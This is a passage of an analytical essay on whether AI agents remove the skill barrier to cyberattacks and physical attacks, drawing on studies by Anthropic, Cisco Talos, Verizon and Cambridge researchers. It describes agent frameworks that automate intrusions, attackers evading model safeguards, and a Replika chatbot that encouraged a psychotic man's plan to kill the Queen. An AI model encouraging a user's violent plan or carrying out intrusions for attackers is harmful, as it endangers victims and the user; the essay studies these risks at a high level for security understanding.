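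None of the weapons cases involved novices. According to Anthropic, the people developing weapons software already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while working on guided rockets. The group test-fired one, which appears to have failed, and asked Claude why within hours. The cases in the biology section involved working scientists, whom Anthropic does not accuse of intending harm. AI saved these people labour in fields they already knew, so the cases cannot show that an outsider could have done the same.

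### Impaired operators

There appears to be no documented cyberattack in which an AI agent did the work for someone known to have been drunk, drugged, exhausted or in a mental crisis. Anthropic's September report describes no operator in that state in any of its cyber, influence, surveillance or weapons cases. The argument that stored instructions could let such a person complete a long operation is therefore untested.

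This gap exists partly because the evidence comes from session logs, which record what somebody typed but seldom let researchers tell why the typing was bad. BabidiGhost's 200 orders a day would mean about one every five minutes for 16 hours a day. He may have been very tired, but he may also have had help or sent orders in bursts. His spelling mistakes are just as ambiguous.

Most of what is known about attackers' impairment comes from physical attacks, because police investigating them look into the attacker's health, relationships and last few months. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. The FBI described him as a decorated veteran struggling with post-traumatic stress disorder and other problems.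 Las Vegas police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and firearms while preparing.

ChatGPT answered questions from Livelsberger, and OpenAI said the answers contained public information and warnings against illegal activity. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but nothing police released suggests that the chatbot organised the attack. Livelsberger made the plan, bought the materials and drove the vehicle. He may well count as impaired, but he was far from unskilled. He had many years of military training, which is a more likely source than ChatGPT of whatever coherence the attack had.

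The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 is even harder to interpret. The explosion killed the bomber, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. Federal investigators said records from an AI chat program showed that a user they believed to be Bartkus had asked about explosives. They also accused another man of sending Bartkus large amounts of chemicals, staying at his home and experimenting with him there. This alleged help makes it impossible to tell how much difference the chatbot made. Whether Bartkus was impaired is also uncertain, because the FBI blamed nihilistic beliefs, which are not the same as reduced attention, memory or judgement.

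An older British case has much better evidence of impairment. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that he had been psychotic at the time. Chail had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, and when he told it about his plan, its replies encouraged him. He surrendered to a police officer without hurting anyone.

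The chatbot seems to have strengthened Chail's resolve, but there is little sign that it improved his plan. A companion that agrees with everything can make an impaired person's poor judgement worse. Agents pose a different danger, because they could make up for that person's poor memory and attention. A system that did both would be more worrying than either, but none of these three men had one. Their chatbots gave them information or encouragement, and the men had to manage their plans themselves.

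### Careful operators are missing from the evidence

Almost everything known about unskilled operators comes from people who, like bandcampro and BabidiGhost, made a mistake that exposed them. The person behind a campaign against cryptocurrency wallets also left a home directory open, and the security company CloudSEK reconstructed that campaign almost day by day. Researchers at Cisco Talos say their larger collection of logs exists because "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts".

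Recovered logs can overrepresent careless operators. Suppose that 1,000 people attack with agents, that half of them are careful, and that 4% of the careless ones expose their logs compared with 0.2% of the careful ones. Researchers would then recover logs from 20 careless operators and one careful operator. They might conclude that nearly all the attackers were careless, although only half were.

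Leaving a server exposed is also an unreliable sign of low skill, and researchers who treat it as one will misclassify some professionals as novices. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups. The servers held the AI messages, stolen passwords and 46 versions of the program that locks victims' files. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes the hackers in the Talos collection as ranging across all skill levels.

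Selective publication is a second source of bias, and it probably makes unskilled attackers look more successful than they are. A low-skilled attacker who breaks into 14 companies is more likely to be written about than one who spends a week working with an agent and fails. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse. The published cases therefore show that an unskilled person can break into an organisation with an agent's help, but not how often such people succeed or what share of attackers they make up.

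Anthropic's cases avoid one of these problems, because the company can see what people ask Claude even if their own servers are secured. But it can see only how its own models are used, and only by accounts it notices. An operator who runs an open-weight model on a private machine would escape both kinds of search. If that operator were unskilled but careful, the victim's investigators would find a competent intrusion but no prompts, and would probably attribute it to a skilled attacker.

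## How far skill still limits what attackers achieve

The published break-ins show that some unskilled operators succeed, but not how much better a skilled operator would do with the same agent. Two 2026 studies address that question and seem to disagree. Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between the technical sophistication of users Anthropic had banned and how dangerous their activity looked. Cisco Talos read prompt logs recovered from attackers and concluded that existing skill largely determines results. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things, and activity can look dangerous without achieving anything.

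### How Anthropic scored 832 banned accounts

Anthropic banned the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks and its own investigators linked them to malicious cyber activity. The researchers chose them from a larger set of accounts banned in that period because these had enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Someone who asked a few clumsy questions and gave up would probably have left too little to analyse.

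Each account's score out of 100 is the sum of three parts. Up to 35 points are for threat, which covers the user's intent, technical sophistication and efforts to avoid detection, as well as outside intelligence about the user. Up to 35 more are for what Anthropic calls vulnerability, meaning how much the model could help with the requested harm and how easily the user could automate it. The remaining 30 are for impact, which covers both actual and potential consequences.

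Risk formulas traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because one missing factor can stop it. But Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserved attention, and multiplying would have hidden some of them. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally creates attack code that can spread from machine to machine. The code is dangerous even though the user means no harm. Another example is a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victims. If that criminal scored 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and zero for impact, multiplying the scores would give zero, while adding them would give 60.

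Because the score is a sum, it does not predict success. A criminal with impressive malware and no victims could outscore one who stole a company's data with a simple trick.

### What a correlation of 0.28 means

Claude graded each user's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. A grade tends to correlate with any total that includes it, so the researchers removed this grade from the total score before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it shows that sophistication accounts for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score.

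If both measures followed a bell curve, this figure would mean that the more sophisticated user in a random pair of accounts has the higher remaining score about 59% of the time, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

The number of techniques a user got help with was an equally poor guide to their risk score (r = 0.27). The median user got help with 16, which the researchers say might have suggested a well-resourced, mature operation five years earlier. The espionage group that scored 100 used 30, fewer than several low-risk users. The type of work was a better guide. The 54 users who had Claude help them move between machines inside a network averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

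The correlation of 0.28 is still poor evidence that skill hardly matters, partly because the grade rates sophistication rather than testing competence. Claude considered how much expertise the work required, whether the tools were custom-made, and how skilled the operator was. If Claude supplied the expertise and made the tools, a novice could get a high grade, while an expert who typed short instructions could get a low one. Random error in either measure also pulls the correlation towards zero. If half the variation in each measure were random error, a true correlation of 0.56 would appear as 0.28.

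The choice of accounts may also have weakened the correlation. It excluded novices who did too little to analyse. They would have had low grades and low scores, so including them would probably have strengthened the correlation. The sample also lacks skilled users who avoided detection and anyone who used only another company's model.

The biggest problem is that the score doesn't measure whether an attack succeeds. Suppose that 100 novices and 100 experts ask for the same help with the same kind of attack, and that five of the novices and 40 of the experts succeed. Anthropic cannot see these outcomes, so everyone gets the same score apart from the sophistication grade. Skill would have no correlation with the rest of the score, even though the experts were eight times as likely to succeed.

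Guru and colleagues also ranked the accounts with and without the sophistication grade, to check whether the grade had created the high-risk group. It had not. The two rankings were almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.96), and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. This is weak evidence about how much skill matters, because removing one of many components from a score usually leaves the order much the same.

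### Riskier work and ready-made scaffolding

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, but users asked for less help with developing tools and more with exploring accounts inside a victim's systems and extracting data automatically. According to the researchers, more low- and mid-skill users were asking for help with live operations as well as preparation. Attackers may therefore have become more dangerous without becoming more skilled, although the researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

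Anthropic says that what separates low-risk from high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", which means getting an agent to link the stages of an attack and choose the next step. ATT&CK has no category for this behaviour. The study's best example is the espionage group that scored 100, but building the group's scaffolding took skill, so the case mostly shows what capable people can do with AI.

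Orchestration could replace skill as the dividing line between attackers only if unskilled people could get it ready-made, and they increasingly can. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed control panels for ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the framework was removed from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The researchers counted internet addresses, so the number of users is unknown, and some may be security testers. But if thousands of people can download good scaffolding, the skill needed to build it limits far fewer attackers.

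### What Cisco Talos found in the logs

Cisco Talos published its study in August 2026. It had files from attackers' own machines, so it could often see what they had built or stolen as well as what they had asked for. The table shows five of the operators the study describes.

| Operator | Skill, as assessed by Cisco Talos | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner building a tool to flood websites with traffic | Little understanding of programming | A basic tool, and apparent control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
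| Sender of bulk email | Intermediate to advanced with email, novice to intermediate at programming | A large but unreliable mailing system |
| French-speaking thief of login details | Intermediate at running attacks, novice to intermediate at programming | Data from 54 systems, with 9,180 on the target list |
| Turkish-speaking cryptocurrency miner | Intermediate at running operations, novice to intermediate at programming | Up to 582 machines mining at once, and some payments |
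| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Junior to intermediate at security, weaker at programming | About 1.9 million password guesses in one attempt, all wrong |

The beginner with the Android TVs knew what the tool should do but not how it worked. AI wrote a basic version, but the hijacked devices did not connect properly and the program was too big for the server. The beginner needed the AI for every repair, and it increasingly refused to help as the tool's purpose became obvious. It is unclear how the beginner got control of the TVs. Cisco Talos thought the beginner might be able to make money from attacks, but did not report that any took place.

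The bulk-mail operator had a more useful mix of abilities. He wanted to send real messages to tens of millions of old email addresses to find out which still worked. He understood how email providers judge and limit senders, and he contributed several of the main design ideas. The AI did the programming, sometimes on instructions as short as "u do it". His knowledge of email helped him catch mistakes, such as a report that implausibly showed all 2,050 messages sent had arrived, and he repeatedly made the AI investigate its earlier work.

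But problems were not always fixed once they were spotted. The digital signatures that let email providers check a message's origin failed throughout the logged period, and Gmail began to limit his mail. The system also queued far more messages than it could deliver. AI let him build something well beyond his programming ability, but a good programmer with the same AI would probably have built a more reliable one.

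Four of the five operators in the table were better at their trade than at programming. AI mainly supplied the programming skill they lacked, so the skill that still mattered was often knowledge of a trade such as email marketing or running servers.

The most capable operators achieved much more. One group built Hephaestus, a system of more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 playbooks that could take an intrusion from research on the victim to lasting access without a human operator. The group broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, in several campaigns over a few months.

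The fairest comparison in the study is between two people who looked for security flaws to report for payment. One, who appeared to be a legitimate researcher, gave the AI a precise list of what to test, what to leave alone and what evidence to keep, and ended up with more than 40 documented findings. The other, who was less experienced, asked for critical flaws of every type at once and, when the results were disappointing, told the AI to try harder without suggesting where to look. Cisco Talos expects reports like that person's to have little value, partly because the sender could not answer questions about them. The AI did most of the work in both cases, so the difference probably came from each person's instructions and ability to judge the output.

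These cases make it plausible that skill matters a great deal, but they do not measure how much, and they are too weak to establish the conclusion that skill "largely determines" results. Cisco Talos gives no success rates by skill level, and the operators it studied had different aims. It also judged skill from the same logs that recorded the results, so an operator whose project kept failing may have looked less skilled because of the failures. In the cryptocurrency miner case, the recovered conversations do not link AI to the mining tools.

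### Knowledge of the task in ordinary work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a much larger study of ordinary work, found a similar pattern in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, regardless of their job or general ability. An accountant who had never written code could count as an expert at writing an accounting program if they knew exactly which rules it had to follow.

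Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required firm evidence, such as a passed test. These figures are adjusted for differences in the type and value of the work, the subject, the month and whether the user had a software job. On a looser standard, novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, compared with 91 to 92% for users rated intermediate or higher.

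Expertise mattered more when something went wrong. Experts still reached verified success in 15% of their sessions that ran into trouble, while novices did so in 4% of theirs. Novices failed without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

A programming background made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people with software jobs achieved verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people with other jobs. This fits the bulk-mail case well. If crime follows the same pattern, AI may help an experienced fraudster who cannot program more than it helps someone new to both fraud and programming.

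Crime may not follow the same pattern, since attackers, unlike accountants, face people trying to stop them. The study also shares a weakness with the Cisco Talos research, because Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. Experts may state more clearly that something worked, which would make their successes easier to verify. Still, the study compares similar tasks on a large scale, and a doubling of the success rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent makes the user's knowledge irrelevant.

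### Mostly familiar techniques

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) used data from Anthropic on 793 banned accounts to test whether AI lets attackers use techniques that few people had mastered. For each technique that users asked about, Verizon counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

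Most users were therefore getting help with things defenders had seen many times. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts as high or critical risk, so the rise in its larger study was mostly from low risk to medium. The two sets of results are not independent, though, because Verizon used 11 months of the data that Anthropic later extended to 12.

Verizon's test is also limited to finding rare techniques that are in the ATT&CK catalogue. It can't detect techniques missing from the catalogue or new ways of combining common ones. An agent that strings 16 ordinary techniques together faster than any human team would not register as unusual in this test.

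Verizon also looked for an effect on real break-ins. Phishing made up 44% of the methods for getting into a network that users asked AI about, but it was the starting point for about 16% of breaches, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write better phishing messages without making them more successful against organisations. That is plausible, but phishing's share could also have stayed level if phishing became more successful and other kinds of attack grew just as quickly.

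Verizon's breach data end in autumn 2025, and Verizon warned that its assessment of AI might be obsolete by the time it was published in May 2026. Its finding that the techniques were familiar seems to have held up. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. According to the agency, the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but attacks had become faster, more thorough and cheaper.

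Familiar techniques can still cause serious damage, as BabidiGhost's hijacked servers show. Lacking new techniques limits an attacker only if the victim has defended against the old ones.

### Raising the floor and the ceiling

Anthropic's evidence is compatible with Cisco Talos's if AI raises both what beginners can achieve and what the best attackers can achieve. Beginners could then reach a useful standard, and ask for help with the same dangerous work as experts, while experts still got better results.

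There is fairly good evidence that AI has raised the minimum that low-skilled attackers can achieve, since operators such as the one in the OALABS logs broke into companies despite obvious gaps in their knowledge. Some broader warnings are less relevant to skill than they sound. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that criminals and state-backed groups are increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. But a group with few resources may be very skilled, and a group can reach many targets without attacking any of them well.

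Hephaestus and AI's growing role in finding unknown flaws are both evidence that the upper limit on what attackers can achieve has risen. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, links the risk of flaws being discovered on a large scale to AI use by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". He does not say that novices could do the same.

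Anthropic's study of ordinary work found that, over seven months, success rates in code-producing sessions rose for people with and without software jobs, while the gap between the two groups stayed at about five percentage points. As a rough test, this is consistent with AI raising the floor and the ceiling at a similar pace, at least when skill is measured by programming background.

In the same study, however, experts did only slightly better than intermediate users, so moderate knowledge was enough to get most of the benefit. But the researchers compared tasks of similar value, and experts' main advantage may be that they can attempt harder ones. In crime, these might include staying hidden in a well-monitored network for months.

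It is also uncertain how much AI has raised each level. None of these studies compares similar people with and without AI, which would take a controlled trial. An operator who succeeded with an agent might have succeeded with an older toolkit, but more slowly, and a skilled group might have broken into the same organisations without AI.

The gap between experts and novices could shrink as models improve, because experts stay ahead only while they can improve on what an agent does alone. Cisco Talos describes a Chinese-speaking operator who mostly supplied goals and login details while an agent took more than 4,200 actions. The agent obtained recordings from surveillance-camera services but failed to take over a server. An expert might have rescued the takeover attempt, but a better model might have succeeded without expert help.

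### Two claims about low skill

A few well-documented cases are enough to show that low skill no longer rules out a serious attack. They don't show that skill no longer matters, which is a much stronger claim. For that to be true, novices and experts with the same agent would have to do about equally well against the same targets. None of the evidence shows this, and both the logs and the study of ordinary work suggest otherwise.

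Repeated attempts help explain how skill can matter while unskilled attackers remain a threat. Suppose that attackers had the same success rates as Claude Code users, 15% for novices and 33% for experts. After ten independent attempts, 80% of novices and 98% of experts would have succeeded at least once, even though an expert is more than twice as likely to succeed on each attempt. Real attempts are not independent, since someone who does not understand why an attack failed may keep failing for the same reason. But an agent makes it easy to try again, and an attacker who does not care which organisation is hit can move on to the next one.

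Low skill did not rule out serious attacks even before AI agents. Teenagers breached TalkTalk in 2015, and Lapsus$ succeeded by deceiving people. The change agents bring is therefore one of degree. Low skill used to rule out most attacks that required someone to write new code, adapt it to the victim and link several stages together, unless the attacker could hire help. An agent can now do much of that for a few dollars.

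Low skill still seems to limit an attacker's choice of targets. BabidiGhost and the firewall attacker both got past weak defences but mostly failed against well-protected networks. Attackers who need to stay unnoticed may also need more skill. The NCSC found that ready-made attack frameworks were easy to detect, though it warned that future versions might not be. A novice with an agent is most dangerous to organisations that have left a known weakness open. According to Verizon, in 2025 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack.

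## Was skill the bottleneck on crime?

Organisations leave so many known weaknesses open that it is surprising criminals don't break into more of them. One explanation is that capable criminals are scarce. If so, agents that let novices attack could increase crime enormously. The argument has four premises:

- Many people are willing to commit crimes using computers.
- Few of them are able to.
- This shortage of ability is what limits the number of attacks.
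- AI supplies the missing ability.

The security analyst Adrian Sanabria has made versions of this argument since 2023. In The Cyber Ranch Podcast's *Will LLM AI Close The Bad Guys’ Skills Gap?*, he reasoned that because so many vulnerable organisations had escaped a breach, criminals must be as short of skilled people as defenders are. That conclusion needs further evidence, since criminals may also leave an organisation alone because they see no way to make money from it or don't want to spend a week attacking it.

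### The unused logins in the Uber case

The best example in Sanabria's *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (2026) is the 2016 breach of Uber. By his account, two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked logins and kept those that opened private code stored on GitHub. More than 100,000 worked. The pair ranked the companies those logins belonged to by website popularity, and Uber came first. Sanabria says they had time to use only one other set of logins before their arrest, leaving 99.997% of them untouched. He concludes that there were too many easy targets and too few attackers.

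The pair had more victims than that. *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy* (US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, 2019) describes how they also tried to extort LinkedIn over data from its subsidiary Lynda.com. Courthouse News' *Former Uber security chief details hunt for hackers behind 2016 data breach* reports that an investigator who interviewed one of the men for Uber named StubHub and Angie's List as further victims. Even 100 victims would have left 99.9% of the logins unused, so this hardly affects Sanabria's main point. But many of those logins probably opened nothing worth stealing, so the pair missed fewer opportunities than the number of unused logins suggests.

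It is less clear that the pair lacked skill. The investigator reported that they had not done this before and were surprised by how easy it was. One of them, Vasile Mereacre, testified that they had copied the method from online forums, according to Courthouse News. Besides bringing in the programmer to help, they gave Uber's login to someone court documents call a "technically proficient hacker", who found the files holding 57 million user records.

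Getting paid took longer. Uber paid $100,000 after three weeks of negotiation, while LinkedIn paid nothing and tried to identify the attackers. At that pace, two people could have extorted only a few dozen companies in a year, however many logins they had. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers lacked time and labour, but weaker evidence that they lacked skill. An agent supplies time and labour, so Sanabria may be right to worry even if he is wrong that attackers lacked skill.

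When the two men pleaded guilty, the FBI's John Bennett spoke of "the most sophisticated cyber actors in the world". He may have meant the FBI's opponents in general, but it was an odd description to use for two beginners. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) observes that people call almost all cybercrimes sophisticated, including very ordinary ones. This habit makes criminal skill look scarcer than it is, which makes the bottleneck argument more persuasive than it should be.

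### Criminals could already rent skill

Even before AI, much cybercrime required little skill from the person committing it. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues used interviews, chat channels and forum posts to study how criminals built shared infrastructure and rented it out. Someone who wanted to knock a website offline could pay a small sum for the attack itself, instead of learning how to do it or buying a tool and working out how to run it. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the study, *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, this reduced the skill barrier "to near zero".

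The rented services still needed people to run them, and most of that work was customer support, maintenance and system administration. It taught few advanced skills and earned little status among hackers, and people were far more likely to leave because of burnout than arrest. This kind of crime was limited mainly by a shortage of people who would put up with dull work. The premise that many people are willing therefore needs qualifying, since plenty may be willing to try crime but fewer are willing to answer customers' complaints for months. AI could ease that shortage without making anyone more skilled.

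Most reported losses also come from crimes that depend on deceiving people. The FBI lists $8.6 billion in losses from investment fraud in 2025 and $3 billion from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a boss or supplier to get a payment. Data breaches accounted for $435 million. These figures include only what victims reported and leave out many of the costs of an intrusion, but they suggest that a shortage of hackers never held back most cybercrime.

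Skill was a more plausible bottleneck for ransomware. The affiliates' larger share of each ransom would make sense if people who could work their way through a network were scarce. The rise of a ransomware group called The Gentlemen also suggests that skill was a bottleneck. According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026), the group went from no victims in August 2025 to 166 in the first quarter of 2026, partly by using a stockpile of access to companies' networks. Its founder had defected from Qilin, another ransomware gang, and the group seems to have added the experience and organisation needed to exploit access that already existed.

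### What criminals on open forums did with AI

The premise that AI supplies ability is essentially Schneier's point that people can now do far more than they have learned to do. Sanabria supports it with research by the consultancy NorForge into criminals' use of Cairn, an open-source program that uses AI models to pursue a goal. Users typed requests as vague as "fetch credit cards", and Cairn found card details and cryptocurrency. About 90% of the attacks failed, but they cost only $4.17 per target, or roughly $50 per success. Sanabria calls the users unskilled because their requests were vague and their control panels were unprotected. That is weak evidence, but at those prices even a complete novice could afford to keep trying.

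In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Cambridge Cybercrime Centre researchers Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) reached a very different conclusion from much broader evidence about cybercriminals. They searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and found 97,895 relevant discussions between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these closely, then extended the search to July 2026 and analysed another 575.

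Until the end of 2025, AI mainly helped people who could already program. They used it instead of searching for error messages and copying code from websites, while novices found ready-made scripts more useful. Experienced users said that a beginner would not know which part of the code had failed, or what to ask the AI to fix. The models' safeguards also limited what users could do. By late 2024, users were complaining that ways to evade the safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week.

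AI coding spread quickly through the forums from January 2026, mostly for ordinary programming that supported a criminal business. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Other people announced that they had finished software with AI's help, then made a new complaint, that they couldn't make money from it. If programming ability had been their main obstacle, some of these projects should have paid off. Hughes and colleagues argue that coding was not a "rate limiting step" for criminal success, because most criminals reused existing code and needed business sense more.

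These findings are the best evidence against the bottleneck argument, but they apply most directly to people who post on open forums. A lone operator such as BabidiGhost has no need to post about what he is doing, and serious criminal groups use private channels. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had made a big difference, somebody would have started selling tools, guides and services based on it. That is reasonable, but ARTEX, which was free, seems to have spread widely without a criminal market. Forum users had also begun to advertise and request AI "skills", presumably instruction files like the playbooks that TrendAI expected criminals to share.

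Hughes and colleagues also raise the possibility that some legitimate programmers may turn to crime if AI puts them out of work. The number of able criminals would then grow because skilled people had become more willing, not because novices had gained skill, as in the bottleneck argument. Forum users were increasingly worried about losing programming work, but there is no count of how many had turned to crime as a result.

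### More attacks for the same money

Ransomware is a useful test of whether more attacks lead to more profit. Gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, according to figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024, but expected the 2025 total to reach about $900 million as it identified more payments. If that is right, total revenue barely changed and the average claimed attack earned about a third less.

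Chainalysis put the share of ransomware victims who paid at 28%, a record low. It credited better incident response, pressure from regulators, and police action that had broken large gangs into small ones, many of which used malware so badly made that victims could recover their files without paying. That last reason is partly about skill, because victims have less reason to pay an attacker who can get into a network but cannot write or obtain reliable ransomware.

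*Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, a company that helps extortion victims, shows the same decline among its clients. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of clients paid when attackers had stolen their data without locking it. The median payment halved from the previous quarter, to $150,000. The *Cyber Extortion Review*, from Coveware's parent company Veeam, gives seven annual averages, in which the share of victims who paid falls from 77% to 24%.

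Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found no such decline. In its survey, 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid the ransom, close to the average for the previous four years. The two sets of figures may both be right, because a company that can't use its files has a stronger reason to pay than one whose files have only been copied. Copying data is usually easier than encrypting it, so the attack that novices with agents can manage is the one victims are less willing to pay for.

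Victims of data theft also have little reason to trust the thief. When police took down LockBit in 2024, they discovered that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 criminals stole customer records from the software company Klue, and somebody reportedly paid them to delete the data. A separate criminal group later had samples of it, along with the victims' names. Each broken promise makes later victims less likely to pay, even if the criminals they are dealing with would have kept their word. Many newcomers with no reputation would probably reduce victims' trust further.

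Criminals also have trouble trusting each other. Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in forum users cheating each other in 2026, often by selling fake access to Claude. A novice who has stolen a database still has to find an honest buyer for it, or an honest partner to handle the extortion, and an AI agent can't guarantee that either is honest.

The market for access to victims' networks also suggests that break-ins are no longer the bottleneck. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to Darkweb IQ figures cited by Chainalysis. A decline in quality could explain the drop, and Darkweb IQ did describe much of the access as cheap and of limited use, but it also described an "oversupply". Access brokers received about $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware victims paid, so buying access was a small cost for the ransomware business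 as a whole.

The criminals who earned most in early 2026 had a different kind of skill. The average payment Coveware recorded rose to $1.88 million even as the median fell, largely because a group called Silent Ransom was extorting law firms. Its members phoned employees while posing as IT support, and some walked into the offices. They relied on nerve and knowledge of how law firms work, and they chose victims with very valuable secrets.

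### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how a second limit changes the effect of AI. Suppose 100,000 people are willing to carry out profitable attacks and 1% of them are able to, which gives 1,000 attackers. AI then raises the share who are able to 10%, or 10,000 attackers. If criminals also need help to launder their earnings, and launderers can serve only 2,000 attackers, then the number who can use what they earn rises from 1,000 to 2,000 instead of 10,000.

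The number of profitable attackers is the smaller of the number who are able and the number launderers can serve. Before AI it is 1,000, and skill is the bottleneck. After AI it is 2,000, and laundering is the bottleneck, so profitable crime doubles instead of growing tenfold. All of that growth happens as the able share rises from 1% to 2%, and the further rise to 10% adds nothing.

This cap doesn't apply to attacks meant only to destroy, because they require no laundering. If the same 100,000 people wanted to wipe hospitals' computers, the number of attackers would grow from 1,000 to 10,000. Far fewer people probably want to do that, but the number of attackers would still grow tenfold.

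The cap on profit is also a poor measure of the harm to victims. The 8,000 attackers who cannot launder money may discover this only after they have attacked somebody. The operator in the OALABS logs had broken into at least 14 companies with no proven profit. Victims have to repair their systems whether or not the attacker profits, and Sophos put the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million. According to The Record, the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times all the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced in 2025.

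Disappointed attackers might eventually give up, which would bring the number back towards 2,000, or they might try something else. Google expects that lower ransomware profits may push some attackers towards harsher extortion or other ways of exploiting their access.

Laundering is probably not the main limit at present. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, using nearly 1,800 active wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier. Ransomware payments were about 1% of the $82 billion, so launderers could presumably handle many more of them. A newcomer may still struggle to find a launderer who won't keep the money. But for extortion, victims' refusal to pay seems to be the more important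 limit, and having more launderers would not ease it.

### Has the limit moved?

If AI had removed a skill bottleneck, there should be more offenders, especially people with no previous record of cybercrime. The main statistics for 2025 and 2026 count complaints, losses and victims, not offenders, and those figures also rise when existing criminals work faster.

Americans filed more than a million complaints with the FBI in 2025 and reported $20.877 billion in losses, both records, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). Only 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for about 4% of the losses. The share was somewhat higher for investment fraud, at $632 million of $8.6 billion, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI warned that the AI figures may be too low, and they almost certainly are,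 because victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote the messages that deceived them. The figures also don't show whether the fraudsters were new to fraud.

Coveware's list of attackers is closer to the evidence needed. "Lone Wolf" was the largest category in the second quarter of 2026, with 17% of cases, after ranking second in the previous quarter. This would be expected if agents let individuals do the work of a gang, but also if police had broken up the gangs, as Chainalysis says they had. Coveware does not say how skilled these attackers were or whether they used AI.

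All of these figures predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in autumn 2026, as well as most of the cases of unskilled operators using agents. The annual statistics for 2025 mostly cover a period when agents were weaker. They are decent evidence that AI had not transformed the profits of extortion by then, but they can't rule out a change in late 2026.

The four premises therefore hold only for some crimes. Skill probably limited intrusions that required navigating an unfamiliar network, and agents have begun to relax that limit. Skill limited fraud and rented attacks much less. In crimes committed for money, an increase in the number of capable attackers is likely to produce many more victims before it produces much more profit.

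### Written instructions and practical know-how

Physical attacks are different because an agent can't carry out the steps. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) challenged the common belief that terrorists could train online without training camps or practical experience. He distinguished *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that a manual can hold, from *mētis*, practical know-how that people get from experience. For example, a beginner can read in a recipe that dough should be kneaded until it is ready, but needs practice to recognize by feel when that is.

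Militants need both *techne*, technical knowledge that can be written down, and *mētis*, practical skill gained through experience. Someone who has only read about an attack may not notice mistakes in their preparations, and may not know how to avoid attention or stay calm when the plan fails. If Kenney is right, online manuals eased the skill bottleneck less than their number would suggest, because they supplied *techne* to people who lacked *mētis*.

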